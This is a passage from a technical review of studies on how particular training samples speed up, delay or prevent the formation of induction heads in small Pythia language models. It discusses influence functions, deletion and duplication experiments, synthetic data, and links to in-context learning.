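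At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Adding a small extra weight ε to sample z adds ε ∇L(z) to that gradient. The model's weights then have to shift by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z) to bring the gradient back to zero. Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the formula for the change in f.

Suppose the model has a single weight, the curvature is 2, the slope of the sample's loss is −0.4 and the slope of f is 3. The weight shifts by 0.4ε/2 = 0.2ε, and f rises by 0.6ε. If the curvature were 0.5, the weight would shift further, by 0.8ε, and f would rise by 2.4ε.

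Influence functions are usually computed for a model's loss on some test text, using all its weights. Chen, Luo and Pan used only the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention head. In Pythia-14M this reduces the number of weights from 14 million to about 16,000, but they still approximated the Hessian. They defined the property f as the amount by which the head's output directly raises the logit of the token to be copied, measured on repeated random sequences. For previous-token heads, they defined f as the attention to the preceding position and used only the query and key matrices.

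Because of this restriction, the influence score leaves out indirect effects. For example, a sample can help an induction head by training the previous-token head below it. The derivation also assumes that training has finished, but the researchers needed scores from the period when the heads were forming. The scores are therefore best treated as a ranking of samples that still has to be tested by retraining.

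### Deleting and duplicating samples

Chen, Luo and Pan retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In each model they chose one strong induction head and scored every training sample (a chunk of 2,048 tokens) in a window around when that head emerged.

| Model | Samples scored | Selected samples |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
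| 160M | 819,200 | 80,000 deleted, 100,000 duplicated |

They describe the selection as at most 10% of the samples, although the duplicated set for the largest model was about 12%. To delete a sample, they left its gradient out of the weight updates. To duplicate samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen training step. In the control runs, they deleted or inserted the same number of randomly chosen samples.

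Deleting the high-influence samples delayed or suppressed the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting random samples had a negligible effect, and inserting random samples did not speed up formation in the same way. The same held for previous-token heads. The curves for deletion and duplication eventually reached similar scores, so the selected samples affected how fast the heads formed more than their final strength.

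Using one head to represent the whole mechanism worked well in the smallest model. Samples selected for a single induction head had about ten times as much estimated influence on the induction heads as on most other heads, and the retraining changed the other induction heads too. In the 160M model, however, some heads weakened while others strengthened, and one lost 0.26 of its induction score. A single head's score is therefore a less reliable measure of copying in the larger model.

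### Repetitive files and synthetic copies

The highest-scoring samples included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". One of the XML files listed the colours of a computer terminal, each encoded as a long, nearly identical string of letters. Once an induction head attends to the matching position in the earlier string, it can predict dozens of tokens in a row. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the repetition in such files is both frequent and highly reliable.

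Chen, Luo and Pan checked whether their method had merely found text with many repeated word sequences. They built a control set that matched the selected samples in properties such as repeated bigrams and trigrams, entropy and domain. Inserting this set had a weaker effect than inserting the selected samples. Samples selected using a version of the influence score based only on where the head attends were also less effective, which suggests that useful samples train copying as well as matching.

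The top 10% of samples supplied up to half of the total positive influence in Pythia-14M. These samples were spread evenly over the period studied, so a sudden supply of repetitive files can't explain why the heads form abruptly. When the researchers replaced the high-influence samples of steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked.

They then used the samples as models for synthetic data. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from Pythia-14M to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Inserting this text raised the induction score at the end of the training interval in all four models:

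| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Ordinary training | With synthetic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The scores of differently treated models converged in the deletion and duplication experiments, so these differences of about 0.05 probably reflect a head start rather than a lasting gain. Templates from Pythia-14M also worked better in the 160M model than the 160M model's own templates, which raised its score only to 0.521. A developer could therefore look for useful patterns in a small model, which needs less compute.

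In Pythia-14M, synthetic samples worked better than natural ones at up to 50,000 insertions, but natural samples worked better at 100,000. Chen, Luo and Pan think the templates become too repetitive in large numbers. Their insertions caused no detectable harm to language modelling or factual recall, whereas the artificial copies in Sabry and Belz's experiment raised perplexity. But the amounts inserted were very different. The 10,000 samples for the 160M model amount to about ten training steps, while Sabry and Belz inserted snippets throughout training.

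### When extra weight helps

The evidence so far concerns which samples help an induction head to form. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that timing also matters, because an example can be useful at one stage of training and harmful at another. In a toy network that learned the features of animals and plants, training on a dog at first helped the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example hindered learning about the sparrow.

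Lee and colleagues measured influence with a covariance similar to the one used to compute susceptibilities. They varied a model's weights near a snapshot and recorded whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. This avoids inverting the Hessian, which is unreliable in the middle of training.

Their theory predicts that influence can peak during a phase change. Suppose that the wandering weights spend a share p of their time in a state with induction and the rest in a state without it. If induction lowers the losses on two tokens by d₁ and d₂, switching between the states adds

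p (1 − p) d₁ d₂

to their covariance. If copying lowers the loss on each token from 6 nats to 1, this term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 25 = 6.25 in the middle of the transition, but only about 0.25 when p is 1%. In a Pythia-14M model that the researchers trained themselves, the influence between repeated tokens in unrelated random sequences did rise sharply as the induction heads formed. Tokens without repetition showed no such rise.

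They then trained a model with 3 million parameters several times from the same starting weights and on the same data. In each run, tokens in induction patterns counted four times as much as usual during one window of 500 steps. Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight during the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to the timing. In later windows, it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000.

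The harm from early weighting seems to conflict with Wang and Murfet's finding that a weight of 4 from the start of training makes the heads form earlier. But Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight on throughout training, so their models also had it when it was most useful. The two studies also chose their tokens differently. Lee and colleagues describe one run for each window, from a single random start, so their result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

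Their result is compatible with Chen, Luo and Pan's finding that high-influence samples from different periods work about equally well when moved into the same window. The kind of text that helps may stay much the same while the model's ability to learn from it changes.

### Why deletion delays the heads and zero weighting prevents them

Chen, Luo and Pan could only delay the heads by removing data, while Wang and Murfet almost entirely prevented them from forming. One reason is that deleting 10% of the samples left plenty of useful data, since almost every long chunk of ordinary text contains repeated bigrams. By Chen, Luo and Pan's scores, the remaining samples still had about half of the positive influence or more. They also deleted samples only during a limited window, whereas Wang and Murfet kept the weights at zero throughout training.

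If all samples were equally useful, the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted would roughly predict the effect of deletion. Leaving out a random 10% of the samples is like reducing the batch size by 10%, which should increase the number of updates before the heads form by about 4%. This fits the negligible effect of random deletion. In another run, Chen, Luo and Pan left out 95%, which should roughly triple the number of updates but not prevent the heads from forming. The induction score did keep rising in that run.

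Whether researchers delete whole samples or individual tokens probably matters even more. Deleting a whole sample removes the places where copying fails as well as those where it succeeds, so copying is still right about as often in the remaining text, apart from the loss of the most repetitive files. Zero weighting removes individual tokens, mainly those where copying succeeds, so the model has less to gain from copying but is still fully penalised when it copies wrongly.

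Zero weighting makes repetition less reliable, in Aoyama and colleagues' sense, at the positions that still count. In their experiments, reliability mattered more than frequency. Zero weighting resembles Hapax in this respect, but Hapax applies an exact rule, while Wang and Murfet's weights depend on a noisier score.

"Prevented" also means only that the heads did not form within about 20,000 steps. In much larger models trained on more varied text, a few prefix-matching heads still developed gradually under Hapax. Zero weighting might likewise only cause a long delay in a larger model, rather than prevent the heads from forming.

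### A change of onset or of slope

Both January studies report that induction heads form earlier with the right data. Yet Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply without significantly changing when the rise began. The studies may disagree partly because they describe timing differently.

A steeper rise can look like an earlier onset, as may have happened in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task. Wang and Murfet compared curves averaged over several runs. The table of results for synthetic data compares scores at a fixed time, so a steeper slope alone could produce the differences it shows.

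The interventions also differed. Aoyama and colleagues changed only the share of chunks with at least one repeated bigram. Chen, Luo and Pan added long chunks they had selected for their effect on an induction head, and Wang and Murfet multiplied the training signal from the relevant tokens by up to four. These stronger changes could move the onset even when changing the share of repetitive chunks doesn't.

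Aoyama and colleagues' experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on the onset. They fitted straight segments to their curves, and doing the same for the 2026 studies would show how much of the speed-up comes from an earlier onset.

### In-context learning that rises and falls with the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning in the models from their deletion and duplication experiments. It declined when they deleted high-influence samples and the induction heads weakened, and improved when they duplicated those samples and the heads strengthened. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads are a foundation of in-context learning, but concede that hidden common causes remain possible.

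Their measure was a difference in loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

in-context learning score = L(500) − average of L over the first 50 tokens

A more negative score means a greater gain from context, and the graphs show the score's absolute value. This is close to the token-loss difference with the sign reversed, but it uses the average loss on the first 50 tokens instead of the loss on the 50th. The earliest tokens are especially hard to predict because they have almost no context, so the score also includes what the model gains from the first few words. The researchers tested no few-shot tasks, extractive or abstractive.

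Copying could account for the whole effect. Repeated bigrams are more common later in a text, so a model that only gets better at copying will improve more around position 500 than over the first 50 tokens.

Şahin and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their ordinary model, the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference disappeared when they excluded positions that copying could predict. Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment supports the claim that data which strengthens induction heads improves in-context learning, as measured by loss. But because they didn't separate out these positions, it doesn't show whether anything other than copying improved.

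This is compatible with the finding that abstractive few-shot learning survives when training suppresses copying. The token-loss difference also collapsed in Şahin and colleagues' models, so the two studies agree where they used similar measures. The abstractive tasks gave a different result, but Chen, Luo and Pan have no results on such tasks. They cite Crosbie and Shutova's ablations to support a link to few-shot learning, but those ablations used letter-pattern and text-classification tasks, whose possible labels already appeared in the prompt's examples.

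To show a real conflict, a study would need to find that deleting high-influence samples harms abstractive tasks more than any general loss of language ability would explain. Pythia models of 14M to 160M parameters are poorly suited to this test because they would probably do badly on many of the tasks even with ordinary training.

Even for in-context learning measured by loss, changing the data doesn't isolate the induction heads. XML files and tables contain exact repetition, but also opening and closing tags, fixed layouts and lists of items that follow one template, so a model can learn several ways of using context from them. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the samples with the highest influence on induction heads included tables of months and values and numbered lists of television episodes. These resemble the parallel structures that contribute to few-shot learning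 without exact repetition. If deleting such text lowered few-shot accuracy, the loss of induction heads would be only one possible reason.

The random controls don't solve this problem, because random samples contain less structure of every kind. The control matched for repeated bigrams and trigrams is better, but Chen, Luo and Pan used it only to compare effects on the heads, not on in-context learning. A more direct test would duplicate the high-influence samples while preventing any head from attending to the previous token, a restriction Singh and colleagues imposed in a small network. If in-context learning still improved, the samples must also be training something other than the usual induction circuit.
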